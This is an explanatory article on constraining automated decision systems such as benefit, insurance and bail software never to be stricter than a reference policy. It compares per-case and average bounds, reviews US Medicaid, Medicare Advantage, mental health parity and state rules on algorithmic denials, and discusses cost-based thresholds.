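# Constraining an automated decision-maker never to be stricter than a reference policy

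## What does "never stricter than a reference policy" mean?

Public agencies, insurers, lenders and courts use software to decide requests or to recommend a decision to an official, such as whether a claimant receives a benefit, an insurer pays for a treatment, or a defendant is released before trial. Such software can leave people worse off than the procedure it replaced. One safeguard is to use the old procedure as a reference policy and forbid the new system from refusing any request the old procedure would have granted. The new system may still grant requests that the old procedure would have refused.

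A policy is a rule, written or learned, that maps the facts of a case to a decision or to a probability of each decision. This usage comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which software learns from rewards. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, defines a policy as a mapping "from states to probabilities of selecting each possible action". For an agency that decides requests for housing benefit, the state is the applicant's file and the possible actions are to approve and to deny. The written rules its staff apply about income, rent and household size are a policy. If they always give the same answer on the same file, each probability is 0 or 1.

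Now the agency trains a model on old files. A training procedure adjusts the model's numerical parameters until its outputs score well on some objective, such as agreement with past decisions or a low rate of overpayment. This produces a second rule that nobody wrote down, called a learned policy. The agency wants to compare it with the written rules, which it trusts. The trusted baseline in such a comparison is the reference policy. Last year's model or the judgement of experienced caseworkers can also serve as the reference, though judgement is much harder to apply again to a new file.

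The comparison usually uses logged decisions. Each record contains the inputs for a past case, the decision, the version of the system that made it and, if that system randomises, the probability of the decision. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) uses the term logging policy for the policy that produced such records, and deals with using them to estimate how well a different policy would perform. The logging policy may differ from the reference policy. If the reference policy is the written rules but caseworkers have departed from them for years, the log shows what the caseworkers did, and the agency has to work out separately what the rules would have given.

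A policy is stricter than the reference on a case when it gives the person concerned a less favourable decision on the same facts. "Less favourable" means worse for that person, regardless of the agency's budget or whether the person was eligible, so a correct refusal still counts as stricter if the reference would have approved. A refusal after the applicant's income doubles does not count, because the facts have changed.

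### The per-case bound

A one-sided bound limits deviation from the reference policy in one direction, here towards strictness. Its strong form, the per-case bound, must hold for every case. For policies with fixed answers, this means the new system must approve every case the reference approves. Denying even one of these cases violates the bound.

Access-control rules in computer security can be compared in exactly this way, because they also map requests (may this user open that file?) to a yes or a no. *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (2025) translates each set of rules into a logical formula whose solutions are the requests that the rules allow. One rule set is strictly more permissive than another if it refuses nothing that the other allows and allows at least one request that the other refuses. The per-case bound needs only the first condition, so a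 new system complies if it is identical to the reference, or if it approves everything. The bound protects applicants from refusals that the reference would not make, but a separate rule is needed to keep the agency from paying everyone.

Checks of this kind can catch strictness that nobody intended. *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, from Amazon Web Services, describes a tool that compares two rule sets over all possible requests and returns one of four answers: equivalent, more permissive, less permissive or incomparable. In its example of a photo-sharing service, the original rule lets users view and comment on any photo they own, and on public PNG or JPEG files. A tidier version splits this into three rules, the last of which blocks access to private files. The tool classes the new version as less permissive, though the two look the same. The blocking rule also locks owners out of their own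 private photos, and each time it denies an owner's request for one, it violates the constraint never to be stricter than the original.

Many learned policies produce a probability instead of a fixed answer. The per-case bound then requires that on every case the new system's probability of approval be at least the reference's. Write r(x) for the probability that the reference approves a case with facts x, and n(x) for the new system's probability. The bound is

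n(x) ≥ r(x) for every x.

With fixed answers, r and n take only the values 0 and 1, and the formula reduces to the implication above.

A system with a higher probability of approval can still deny a case that the reference approves. Suppose the reference approves a certain kind of request with probability 0.7 and the new system with probability 0.8, which satisfies the bound. If the two systems draw independently, the reference approves and the new system denies in 0.7 × 0.2 = 14% of such cases. *Policy learning under constraint* (2026) makes the same point about two people under a single policy. With independent draws, the person with the higher probability may still get the lower recommendation. One remedy in that paper is a fixed threshold, which also works for comparing two policies. If both systems approve exactly when their probability reaches the same threshold, then n(x) ≥ r(x) ensures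 that the new system approves whatever the reference approves. Another remedy is to draw one random number between 0 and 1 for each case and have both systems use it, each approving if the number falls below its own probability. Without a method like these, a single denial where the reference approved does not establish a breach, and an auditor must compare the probabilities.

### The average bound

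The weaker form, the average bound, applies only to a rate or mean over many cases. The new system's overall approval rate must be at least the reference's, but the system may still deny individual cases that the reference would approve. The per-case bound implies the average bound, since raising some numbers and lowering none cannot reduce their mean, but the average bound does not imply the per-case bound.

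Suppose 1,000 people apply. The reference approves 800 of them and denies 200. The new system approves 50 of those 200, but it denies 20 of the 800.

| | New system approves | New system denies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference approves | 780 | 20 | 800 |
| Reference denies | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Total | 830 | 170 | 1,000 |

The new system approves 830 requests and the reference approves 800, so the new system meets the average bound by three percentage points. It fails the per-case bound because it denies 20 requests that the reference approved. The difference between the two approval rates equals the share of cases newly approved minus the share newly denied, here 5% − 2% = 3%, and the average bound constrains only that difference. A system that denied 200 of the 800 would still meet the average bound if it approved all 200 that the reference denied.

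The 20 denials are 2% of all requests, 2.5% of the requests the reference would have approved, and nearly 12% of the new system's denials, so how serious they seem depends on which total they are compared with.

The average bound also depends on who applies. Suppose only 15 people like the 50 apply the following year, while both policies and the rest of the applicant pool stay the same. The new system then has 15 new approvals against 20 new denials, so it fails a test it passed a year earlier. The per-case bound gives the same result in both years because it covers all possible cases, whether or not they occur.

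Published statistics tend to be averages. The US federal regulation *Coverage and authorization of services* (eCFR) requires companies that run Medicaid health plans to publish the percentages of prior authorization requests they approved and denied, aggregated over all items and services. Medicaid is public insurance for people on low incomes, and prior authorization is the insurer's approval that a patient needs before a treatment. Those percentages don't show whether any patient was denied a treatment that the state's own program would have covered.

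Human decision-makers differ in this way, which is some reason to expect that a set of rules and a model would too. Norris (2017), in *Judicial Errors*, studied Canadian judges who hear refugee appeals and estimated that judges who approve the same share of claimants still disagree on 13% of all claimants. Because their approval rates are equal, the disagreements must split evenly. Each judge would therefore meet an average bound set by the other, while refusing some claimants the other would accept, about 6.5% of the total.

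Norris inferred this figure from a statistical model of a two-stage court. Panels of judges provide more direct evidence, because several judges vote on the same case. Sigstad's *Monotonicity among Judges* (2026) gives the example of Castro and Coelho, two appeal judges in São Paulo who decided 59 cases together. Coelho was stricter in 14% of the cases, Castro was stricter in 3%, and they voted alike in the rest. Castro was more lenient than Coelho on average, but still failed the per-case bound against Coelho in about two cases.

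*Are strict judges always strict?* (2026), Sigstad's plain-language summary from BI Norwegian Business School, reports that across courts, the assumption that a generally stricter judge is stricter in every case fails in up to half of the cases where judges disagree. That figure looks worse than the Castro and Coelho numbers partly because a panel of five or nine judges contains many pairs, any of which can break the pattern. When Sigstad compared only the strictest and most lenient judges on each panel, the generally more lenient judge was the stricter of the two in 4.3% of cases in the São Paulo appeal court, 2.6% in the Brazilian Superior Court and 1.1% in the US Supreme Court. Violations are therefore rarer when judges differ widely in average leniency, but they still occur.

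Economists call the per-case property monotonicity, and they need it, or something close to it, when they use the random assignment of cases to judges as a natural experiment. In *Leniency Designs*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2025) explain that all the decision-makers must rank the cases in the same order and differ only in where they put the cutoff. They doubt that this holds at the patent office, where examiners probably weigh usefulness, novelty and non-obviousness differently. Mistakes also make the rankings differ. The paper cites work on radiologists in which differences in skill account for about 40% of the variation in leniency.

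The housing agency's new model cannot produce violations if it keeps the reference's ranking of files and only lowers the threshold. But the usual reason to train a new model is to rank files by a new score, and in that case the agency should expect violations unless it lowers the threshold a lot.

### Graded decisions

Most decisions involve more than a yes or no. The agency also sets how much a household receives and for how long, and a criminal court sets the severity of a sentence. If the possible decisions can be ranked from strictest to most lenient, the definitions carry over directly, and the new system must treat each person at least as leniently as the reference does. For random decisions, the condition must hold at every level. With benefits, for example, the new system must be at least as likely as the reference to grant 100 or more, 200 or more, and so on. Comparing means is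 not enough, because a policy that pays 1,000 or nothing on the toss of a coin has the same mean as one that always pays 500, but half of its claimants get nothing.

When decisions are measured on two or more scales, it may be impossible to say which is stricter. Suppose the reference policy would grant a household 500 a month for 12 months, and the new system grants 400 a month for 18 months. The new system is stricter on amount but more lenient on duration, and the numbers alone don't determine which matters more. Strictness is then only a partial order, meaning that some pairs of decisions can't be ranked.

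Whole policies can be unordered in the same way. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* ranks one policy at least as high as another only if its expected return, the reward it collects over time, is at least as great in every state. The chapter calls this a partial ordering. The new system in the 1,000-request example and its reference are also unordered because each approves requests that the other denies, and the AWS tool would label them incomparable.

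"Never stricter" has two possible meanings when outcomes are incomparable, a problem that yes-or-no decisions don't raise. It can mean that every component of the outcome must be at least as favourable as under the reference, which rules out the 18-month benefit. Or it can mean only that no outcome may be clearly worse, that is, lower on some component and higher on none. This allows the 18-month benefit, but it would also allow a benefit of 1 a month for 13 months. The Medicaid regulation, on its natural reading, uses the first meaning, because it requires a plan's services to be no less in amount, duration and scope than those under the state's directly paid program. That protects patients better but forbids some trades they might welcome.

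Another option is to convert everything to one scale, such as total payment. The 18-month benefit then comes out ahead, by 7,200 to 6,000, but it averages only 400 a month, which doesn't cover a household's rent of 450. Courts in British India struggled with the same difficulty in criminal sentences, because an appeal court there could alter the nature of a sentence "but not so as to enhance the same". Some cases were easy. In *Queen-Empress vs Lachmi Kant* (Aikman, 1896), a magistrate had fined a man 50 rupees, with two months in prison if he did not pay. On appeal, a second magistrate replaced the fine with six months' rigorous imprisonment and claimed that he had changed only the "form" of the punishment. Aikman, deciding the case for the Allahabad High Court, restored the fine.

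A later case in the same court was harder to decide. Two men had each received a month in prison and a fine of 5 rupees, with another week in prison if they did not pay. The appeal magistrate cut the prison term to the three days they had already served and raised the fine to 100 rupees, with a month in prison if they did not pay that. Under earlier rulings from Bombay and Madras, a court would have converted the whole sentence into prison time. By that measure the new sentence was no heavier, since a man who paid neither fine would spend less time in prison under the new sentence than under the old one.

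Piggott (1914), in *Emperor vs Mehar Chand And Anr*, objected that serving the extra month did not cancel the fine, which the court could still collect. He preferred a Calcutta ruling that no general rule was possible and that a court had to consider the effect of each alteration. In the end he looked for a sign that the two men thought the fine heavier than a month in prison, found none, and let the sentence stand.

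Piggott's approach most closely tracks the harm the bound is meant to prevent, but its results differ from person to person, and an automated check cannot apply it on its own. The housing agency could fix the weights in advance or require the bound to hold on every component. Where a household's outcomes are incomparable, the agency could also offer both packages and let the household choose.

### Two-sided limits and the mirror image

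Developers who want a new model to stay close to an old one often count deviations in both directions. One such measure is predictive churn, the share of cases on which the old and new models differ. Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues (2024) point out in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* that models with accuracies of 90% and 91% may differ on as few as 1% of cases or as many as 19%, and that a more accurate model can still deny loans to applicants whom its predecessor would have approved.

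Churn in the 1,000-request example is 7%, from 50 new approvals and 20 new denials. The system would exceed a 4% cap even after the agency repaired all 20 violations, because the new approvals alone amount to 5%. A system whose only changes were 20 new denials would meet the same cap. A two-sided limit on each case can also allow stricter decisions. If n(x) may lie anywhere within 0.05 of r(x), the new system can lower every applicant's chance of approval by five percentage points. A KL penalty, often used to keep a learned policy near its reference during training, also penalizes deviation towards both leniency and strictness.

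Research on model updates uses a one-sided count that comes closer. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) measures the negative flip rate, the share of cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. In *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), the reference is a model that can already answer questions, and the task is to teach it to abstain from unanswerable ones while limiting the loss of previously correct answers. The paper takes its form of constraint from earlier work that held the negative flip rate to zero or to a set maximum. Violations could be limited in the same way. The system in the example would pass with a maximum of 25 per 1,000, while a maximum of zero would be the per-case bound applied to those 1,000 cases.

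Negative flips differ from violations. Counting negative flips requires knowing the right answer in each case, while identifying violations requires only comparing each decision with the reference's. If 12 of the 20 newly denied households were actually ineligible, only the other 8 denials are negative flips, but all 20 violate the per-case bound. If any of the 50 newly approved households is ineligible, its approval is a negative flip but not a violation.

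Reversing the inequality to n(x) ≤ r(x) gives the rule "never more permissive than the reference". Computer security uses this version because the mistake people fear there is letting someone in. AWS's *Checks for validating policies* describes a check that tests whether an edited policy grants new access compared with a reference policy, such as the existing version. In an example on its security blog, AWS runs this check automatically whenever a programmer proposes a change to the code. Applied to the benefit requests, the check would flag the 50 new approvals but not the 20 new denials. A system under both rules has to match the reference on every case.

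## Which laws already impose such a rule?

The clearest examples come from US health insurance. Medicaid and Medicare both hire private insurers to run part of their coverage (Medicare is the public program for people over 65 and some people with disabilities). Federal rules forbid those insurers from applying stricter conditions than the public program does. Mental health law uses nearly the same wording to compare limits on mental health care with limits on other medical care. Several states also let software approve care but not deny it.

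### Fixed payments and the gain from denials

Medicare and Medicaid each have two ways of paying for care. Under the older one, fee-for-service, the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service. Medicare's version is called traditional Medicare. Under the other, the government pays a private company a fixed sum per member per month, and the company pays for the care. This is called managed care in Medicaid and Medicare Advantage in Medicare. More than half of the people in Medicare have chosen Medicare Advantage.

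Suppose a plan receives $1,000 a month for a member whose doctor requests a $15,000 operation. The plan collects $12,000 that year whether or not it approves the operation, so a denial initially saves it $15,000. It may lose some of that later if the member gets sicker, wins an appeal or changes plans. A Medicare Advantage company that spends less than 85% of its revenue on care and quality improvement must also repay the shortfall. These losses and repayments reduce the gain from denials but don't eliminate it. Under fee-for-service, the incentive is the opposite, because a hospital earns more by providing more care.

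Plans control spending mainly through prior authorization. The health research group KFF counted nearly 53 million prior authorization decisions in Medicare Advantage in 2024, according to the American Hospital Association (AHA). The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs both programs, accepts the practice as a way to contain costs and spare patients unnecessary care. Its rules therefore allow prior authorization but restrict the grounds for denial.

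Under Medicaid's managed care rules, a plan also may not pay reviewers in a way that rewards them for denying medically necessary care. The plan itself still keeps whatever it does not spend of its fixed payment.

### Medicaid managed care

Under 42 CFR 438.210, a Medicaid plan's contract with the state must define medically necessary services in a way that is "no more restrictive than that used in the State Medicaid program". The comparison covers numerical limits, such as a maximum number of visits, and other limits, such as having to try a cheaper drug first. The state's side of the comparison comes from its statutes, regulations and other official policies and procedures, so the reference policy is largely a set of documents.

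The clause on amount, duration and scope requires a plan's benefits to be "no less than" those of fee-for-service Medicaid. If the state program covers 30 physiotherapy visits a year, the plan may cover 40 but not 20.

A plan can satisfy one clause and break the other. For example, it might keep the 30 visits but treat physiotherapy as necessary only when the patient is likely to improve, while the state also pays for therapy that keeps a patient from getting worse. A patient with a progressive disease would then get none of the 30 visits, which the clause on medical necessity is meant to prevent.

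It's less clear whether a plan may add a requirement that the state program lacks, because the regulation doesn't explain how two of its provisions fit together. One allows limits for "utilization control", meaning control over how much care members use, as long as the care can still reasonably achieve its purpose. On that basis, a plan could require prior authorization for a scan that the state covers without it. Even if the plan applied exactly the state's criteria, the patient could wait up to seven days for a standard decision, or longer if the plan extends the deadline, and a reviewer could make a mistake. Under the other provision, the plan's definition of medical necessity may not be more restrictive than the state's, including in its treatment limits, and prior authorization is a standard example of a non-numerical treatment limit.

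Under the regulation, only a person with appropriate expertise may refuse a request or authorize less than the doctor asked for, and the plan must notify the patient of that decision in writing. Approvals have no such requirement, so a plan may automate them.

### Medicare Advantage

Medicare Advantage plans must by statute cover nearly everything that traditional Medicare covers. For years, CMS said in its managed care manual that a plan's own coverage criteria therefore had to be "no more restrictive than Traditional Medicare's national and local coverage policies". CMS writes the national policies, and regional contractors that process Medicare claims write the local ones.

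That wording is a one-sided bound, but it was weak in practice because a manual has less legal force than a regulation, and many treatments had no national or local policy to compare a plan's criteria against. After the health department's inspector general reported in 2022 that plans had denied requests that met Medicare's coverage rules, CMS wrote a tighter limit into regulation, starting with coverage in 2024.

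Under the current eCFR text of 42 CFR 422.101, plans "may not deny coverage for basic benefits based on coverage criteria not specified" in the section. The permitted criteria include the national and local policies and the general conditions in Medicare law, such as those for hospital admission, nursing facilities and home health care. An auditor can now identify the criterion a plan used and check whether it is on the regulation's closed list, instead of having to judge whether it was harsher than Medicare's, as under the manual.

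AHA (2025) gave CMS an example from one of its member hospitals. Medicare generally pays for an inpatient stay when the admitting doctor expects the patient to need hospital care across two midnights. The patient met that test and stayed past the second midnight, but a large national plan refused to pay for an inpatient admission because the case did not meet the plan's own criteria for acute care. If the hospital's account is right, the denial was a clear violation. Hospitals lose money on such denials, so their association has a reason to look for them, and one case doesn't show how common they are.

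The closed list has an exception in paragraph (b)(6), which lets a plan write its own criteria where Medicare's are "not fully established". This applies when Medicare has no criteria for a treatment, when a Medicare policy expressly allows coverage beyond the conditions it lists, or when a plan cannot apply a general provision consistently without something more specific. The plan must base its criteria on widely used treatment guidelines or strong clinical studies, and must publish the criteria, the evidence and its reasons.

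These gaps have no reference decision to compare with, so the regulation requires evidence instead. A plan that adds detail to a general provision must show that the clinical benefits are highly likely to outweigh any harm, including harm from delayed or reduced access to care. According to the AHA letter, CMS found this test hard to enforce. Plans typically tried to meet it by pointing out that a patient who does not get a treatment avoids its risks, which is true of almost any treatment.

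Plans may still be more lenient, but CMS controls how they pay for it. A plan that covers a service when Medicare's conditions are not met must usually count it as a supplemental benefit and budget for it separately, as CMS explained when it published the rule (Federal Register, 2023). An older exception applies to skilled nursing facilities. Traditional Medicare normally pays for a stay in one only after three days in hospital, but a plan may waive that requirement and treat the nursing care as an ordinary benefit.

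The regulation also covers cases where the reference policy varies by area. A local plan that spans several such areas may use one area's policy throughout, but only if it chooses the policy most beneficial to its members and CMS approves the choice. Regional plans, which cover larger territories, may choose any single area's policies without approval. A member of a regional plan can therefore face a stricter local policy than a neighbor in traditional Medicare.

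The regulation restricts the criteria a plan may use, but CMS's explanation of it also covers outcomes. In the Federal Register, the agency wrote that a plan's procedures, whatever they are called, may not lead to denials where traditional Medicare "would cover and pay for the item or service". Traditional Medicare pays most claims without reviewing them in advance, so it probably pays for some care that its written criteria exclude. A reference policy based on what Medicare actually pays for would therefore be more lenient than the written criteria. It would also change whenever Medicare changed how it checks claims, as it has begun to do in a pilot called WISeR. The regulation uses the written criteria, which are easier to apply to a single case.

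### CMS and algorithms

The 2024 limits apply however a plan makes its decisions. CMS explained how they apply to software in an FAQ sent to plans on February 6, 2024. A plan may use an algorithm to help make decisions, but it remains responsible for following the coverage rules. Each decision must be based on the individual patient's medical history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes, so an algorithm that decides from a larger data set instead does not comply.

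CMS's main example was software that predicts how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. A plan may use the prediction, but it may not end coverage just because the predicted number of days has passed. It must first reassess the patient's condition. A plan may not refuse a hospital admission based on an algorithm alone. The guidance also barred plans from using software to apply unpublished criteria or to change published criteria over time. The ban on changing criteria matters for learned policies because a model that a plan keeps retraining on new claims can become stricter without anyone deciding that it should.

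CMS (2024) proposed going further in November of that year. It proposed defining "internal coverage criteria" as any policies, measures, tools or guidelines that a plan relies on to judge medical necessity and that Medicare's own rules do not expressly state. This included products from outside companies. The proposal would also have banned criteria that exist only to reduce the use of a service, and criteria that automatically deny a benefit without regard to the patient's circumstances. AHA supported the definition and reported that plans were denying care by citing commercial criteria sets such as InterQual and MCG, sometimes without letting the hospital see them.

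A separate part of the proposal dealt with artificial intelligence and was about fairness among members. Skilled Nursing News' *CMS Rule Fails to Put Restrictions on Medicare Advantage Plans' AI Use* describes the aims of this part as preventing bias and promoting equitable access. A plan could satisfy such a rule by being equally strict with everyone, so the definition of coverage criteria mattered more for holding plans to traditional Medicare's standard.

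Neither part became law. CMS (2025) announced in April 2025 that it was not finalizing the AI provisions, and Patil and Graham (2025) report that it also left out the clearer definition of internal criteria. The 2024 limits stayed in force, so a plan that relies on a commercial tool still has to meet them. Without the clearer definition, however, the plan has more room to argue that the tool is not a coverage criterion.

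The same final rule did add a small one-way limit, which restricts a plan's ability to reopen and change its approval of a hospital admission, according to ADvancing States' *2026 Policy for Medicare Advantage and Medicare Prescription Drug Benefit Programs*. The reference here is the plan's own earlier decision on the same patient.

Later rules have focused on other subjects. The agency's summary of the *Contract Year 2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Final Rule* (2026) emphasizes enrollment and star ratings, the quality scores that bring plans bonus payments. In November 2026 CMS proposed a much larger set of changes for 2028, in Federal Register document 2026-23960. Pifer Parduhn (2026) reports in *CMS proposes $100B cut to Medicare Advantage star ratings pay* that the proposed changes to star ratings would cut payments to plans by more than $100 billion over a decade. A news summary,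 *CMS proposes Medicare Advantage food and coverage changes* (2026), mentions electronic prior authorization but no change to coverage criteria or to the use of algorithms. The proposal does not affect current coverage, and CMS is taking comments for 60 days after publication.

A smaller bonus pool would not change the basic incentive either, because a plan that receives a fixed payment saves the same amount from each denial.

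### Mental health parity

The Mental Health Parity and Addiction Equity Act of 2008 also uses the words "no more restrictive", but the reference policy is part of the same insurance plan. A plan's limits on mental health and addiction treatment may be no more restrictive than the predominant limits it applies to substantially all medical and surgical benefits. The law covers most employer and individual insurance, and similar rules apply to Medicaid managed care.

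Regulations from 2013 specify how to calculate this for numerical limits. They divide benefits into classes, such as outpatient care within the plan's network. A type of limit applies to "substantially all" medical benefits in a class if it covers at least two-thirds of the plan's expected spending on them. The "predominant" level is the one that applies to more than half of the spending subject to that type of limit.

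Suppose a plan expects to spend $10 million on outpatient medical care, and patients owe a copayment (a fixed charge per visit) on $8 million of it. The copayment is $30 on $5 million and $20 on the other $3 million. Because copayments apply to more than two-thirds of the total spending, and the $30 copayment applies to more than half of the $8 million, the plan may charge up to $30 for a therapy session. If copayments applied to only $6 million, which is less than two-thirds of the total, the plan could not charge one for therapy. The reference is calculated from spending on many benefits, but the resulting limit applies to every therapy patient.

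For limits that can't be compared as numbers, such as prior authorization, the 2013 mental health parity regulations require a plan to use processes and standards for mental health care that are comparable to those for medical care, and to apply them no more stringently. A plan can't test a request for depression treatment against its rules for knee surgery, so it has to compare the methods it uses for each. In 2020, Congress required plans to document that comparison, starting in 2021.

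A 2024 regulation also addressed outcomes by requiring plans to collect data on how their limits affect access to care, and to act when the data showed material differences between mental health and medical care. An employers' group sued over the regulation in January 2025. That May, the federal departments in charge announced that they would not enforce its new parts until 18 months after a final decision in the lawsuit. Their announcement left the statute, the 2013 regulations and the requirement for written comparisons in place.

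Parity law does not apply to Medicare Advantage. A plan can match traditional Medicare's coverage criteria exactly and still be stricter by charging patients more. According to a CMS analysis cited in AHA's letter, traditional Medicare charged patients 20% for most treatment, while plans could charge up to 50%, and about a quarter of companies charged more than traditional Medicare for psychiatric services.

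### State laws on automated denials

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may do so, after considering the patient's own history and circumstances. Insurers may still let software approve requests.

This arrangement produces a one-sided bound even though the law names no reference policy. If software can approve but only a clinician can deny, a request fails only when the software does not approve it and the clinician denies it, so the combined system is never stricter than the clinician acting alone. This holds only if the clinician decides as he or she would have without the software. A clinician who defers to the software's recommendation to deny is no longer an independent reference.

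States that passed similar laws in 2025 worded them differently. Maryland's, like California's, bars AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care. Texas bars reviewers from using an automated system to make an adverse decision "wholly or partly". Nebraska's law, in force since January 2026, only bars insurers from using an algorithm as the sole basis for a denial, so a clinician may rely on its output along with something else. Arizona's took effect in July 2026 and requires a medical director to review each denial personally and use independent judgement. It addresses deference to the software most directly, but it is hard to prove from a signature that the director judged independently.

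Many patients fall outside these laws, because federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage, and employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves are largely exempt from state insurance law. Patil and Graham describe a bill in Congress that would allow only physicians to issue denials in Medicare Advantage.

The table sets out how the rules differ.

| Rule | Reference | Per case or average | What it limits |
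|---|---|---|---|
| Medicaid, medical necessity | The state program's definition | Per case | Criteria |
| Medicaid, amount, duration and scope | Fee-for-service Medicaid's benefits | Per case | Outcomes (services provided) |
| Medicare Advantage, coverage criteria | Traditional Medicare's criteria, where they exist | Per case | Criteria |
| CMS guidance on algorithms | The same criteria, applied to the patient's own record | Per case | Process |
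| Medicare Advantage, approved admissions | The plan's earlier approval | Per case | Outcomes |
| Parity, limits in numbers | The plan's predominant medical limit | Per limit, with a reference computed from total spending | Criteria (charges and visit limits) |
| Parity, other limits | The plan's methods for medical care | Neither, since it compares methods | Process |
| State laws on automated denials | The reviewing clinician's judgement | Per case | Process |

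None of these rules sets a limit on an average. Yet the figures that Medicare Advantage companies must publish from 2026 are averaged over all services, as Medicaid's are. Patil and Graham point out that they are also averaged over whole contracts, which can combine dozens of plans.

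## When should the bound run in one direction only, and what does that cost?

The insurance rules above restrict denials and leave most approvals alone. That makes sense if a wrong denial does more damage than a wrong approval, but lawmakers could also address that difference with a milder rule that insurers must be more certain before they deny. Decision theory gives an exact form of this rule. A hard bound needs a further justification because it forbids even correct denials.

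### From the cost of errors to a threshold

Suppose the housing agency's model estimates, for each file, the probability p that the household is eligible. A wrong approval costs 2,000, the part of an overpayment that the agency never gets back. A wrong denial costs 6,000, mostly because a household that can't pay its rent may lose its home. Correct decisions cost nothing. The expected cost is then (1 − p) × 2,000 for approving a file and p × 6,000 for denying it, so approval is cheaper when p is above 2,000 / (2,000 + 6,000), or 25%.

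With A for the cost of a wrong approval and D for the cost of a wrong denial, the agency should approve when

p ≥ A / (A + D).

In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derives a slightly more general rule in which correct decisions can also have costs. If the two errors cost the same, the threshold is 50%. At a threshold of 25%, the agency is right to pay many households that are probably ineligible.

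The same arithmetic can favor refusal. In one of Elkan's examples, a bank decides whether to approve a credit card payment. The bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. When it approves a payment, it loses the whole amount if the payment is fraudulent and earns 2% if it is legitimate. The bank should therefore refuse a $1,000 payment when the chance of fraud exceeds about 4%, and a $50 payment when it exceeds about 23%.

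A threshold still lets the new system be stricter than the reference on particular files. Suppose the agency's written rules approve a household, but the same bank account appears on six other claims, so the model puts p at 5%. Approving the claim would cost 1,900 on average, and denying it would cost 300. The threshold rule denies the claim, while the per-case bound requires the agency to approve it, at an extra expected cost of 1,600. At 5%, approval would be cheaper only if a wrong denial cost more than 38,000. At 0.1%, a wrong denial would have to cost about 2 million. However high the cost of a wrong denial, a low enough p can justify denying a claim. Unequal costs alone therefore support a lower threshold but not a hard bound.

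The bound's total cost depends on how often the reference is wrong where the two policies disagree. In the 1,000-request example, the new system denied 20 households that the reference approved. If 8 of them are eligible, restoring all 20 prevents 48,000 in costs from wrong denials and adds 24,000 in overpayments, so the bound is worth having. If only 1 is eligible, it prevents 6,000 and adds 38,000. The two amounts are equal when 5 of the 20 are eligible, which is the same 25% threshold as before.

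If the model's probabilities are accurate and the agency has the costs right, the system denies only files below the threshold, and the bound can only raise the expected cost. The bound helps when the probabilities or costs are wrong, or when whoever supplies them has the wrong motives.

### Reasons to go further than a threshold

An entitlement is the most direct reason for a one-directional bound, because it doesn't depend on the size of either error. If the law grants housing benefit to every household below an income limit, the agency can't refuse an eligible household even if such refusals save more than they cost. It also can't make up for a refusal by paying someone else, so an entitlement calls for a per-case bound rather than an average one.

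The argument covers only what the law grants. If a caseworker once misread a payslip and approved a claim, the next applicant has no right to the same error, so the written rules are a better reference here than past decisions. If the rules are too generous because of a drafting error or a loophole, the bound preserves the mistake until someone amends them. Amending the rules is slower than letting a model correct the mistake, but it happens in public.

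A decider that profits from denials, such as a health plan on fixed payments, can justify more of them because it usually supplies the values for A, D and p in the threshold formula. A payer that counts only 500 of the 6,000 a wrongly refused household loses would set the threshold at 80% instead of 25%. It could also leave the official threshold at 25% and use a model that underestimates p. Outsiders can't easily check the loss figure or the probabilities, but they can compare a denial with what the reference would have decided.

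This second reason depends on how the decision-maker is paid. If the agency delegates the decision to someone who gains nothing from a denial, the case for a bound weakens. A broker who earns a commission on every loan gains from approvals, so the same argument supports the opposite bound, that the broker never be more lenient than the reference policy.

Irreversible harm alone doesn't justify a hard one-directional bound. An agency that approves a doubtful claim can stop the payments next month when better information arrives, but it can't undo an eviction that follows a denial. That is a good reason to set D high, which the threshold formula allows. A hard bound is justified only if nobody can estimate the harm well enough to put a number on it and the irreversible harm is all on one side. In bail decisions it is on both sides, since a defendant never gets back months in jail, and a victim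 may never recover from an assault by someone the court released.

Appeals also affect the threshold through D. Suppose a successful appeal turns a wrong denial into a delay that costs the household 500. If 80% of wrongly refused households appeal and win, a wrong denial costs 1,600 on average and the threshold rises to 56%. If only 10% do, the average cost is 5,450 and the threshold is 27%. An effective appeals process therefore justifies a stricter system, though this calculation leaves out the cost of running it.

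Weak appeals also cause damage that the formula misses. The agency can audit the people it pays but may never hear again from those it turns away, so its estimates of p for such people can stay wrong for years. A threshold based on those estimates will be wrong too. A bound limits the damage without needing the estimates. Even so, weak appeals and irreversible harm mainly strengthen the case for a bound where an entitlement or a conflict of interest already justifies one.

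### Harm measured against a baseline

A middle option between a threshold and a hard bound is to treat making someone worse off as worse than failing to help them. Many people think this way, as in the medical principle "do no harm". *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* (Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang, 2022) builds the idea into a method for learning policies from data.

An ordinary utility function assigns a value to what happened, but theirs is counterfactual, meaning it also depends on what would have happened under the other decision. For a treatment that can save or kill, there are four kinds of patient, and the table gives the value of treating each kind compared with not treating.

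| | Would survive untreated | Would die untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Would survive if treated | Harmless: −c | Useful: g − c |
| Would die if treated | Harmful: −l − c | Useless: −c |

Here g is the gain from saving a patient, l is the loss from killing one, and c is the cost of the treatment. A standard utility function assigns the same value to both treated patients in the bottom row because both died. Setting l above g makes causing a death worse than failing to prevent one.

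If the treatment costs nothing, the best policy treats patients with characteristics x when

τ(x) ≥ ((l − g) / g) × h(x),

where τ(x) is the average effect of treatment on survival and h(x) is the share of such patients whom treatment would kill. Suppose it would save 15 of every 100 patients and kill 5. The average effect is 10 percentage points, and with equal weights the doctor should treat. If a death caused by treatment counts four times as much as a life saved, the right-hand side is 3 × 5 = 15 points and the doctor should not.

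No experiment can measure h(x) directly, because nobody sees the same patient both treated and untreated. A trial of this treatment might show that 60% of treated patients and 50% of untreated patients survive. Those figures fit either a treatment that saves 10 in 100 and kills none or one that saves 50 and kills 40. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore compute the lowest and highest values of h(x) that the data allow and choose the policy whose worst case is least bad.

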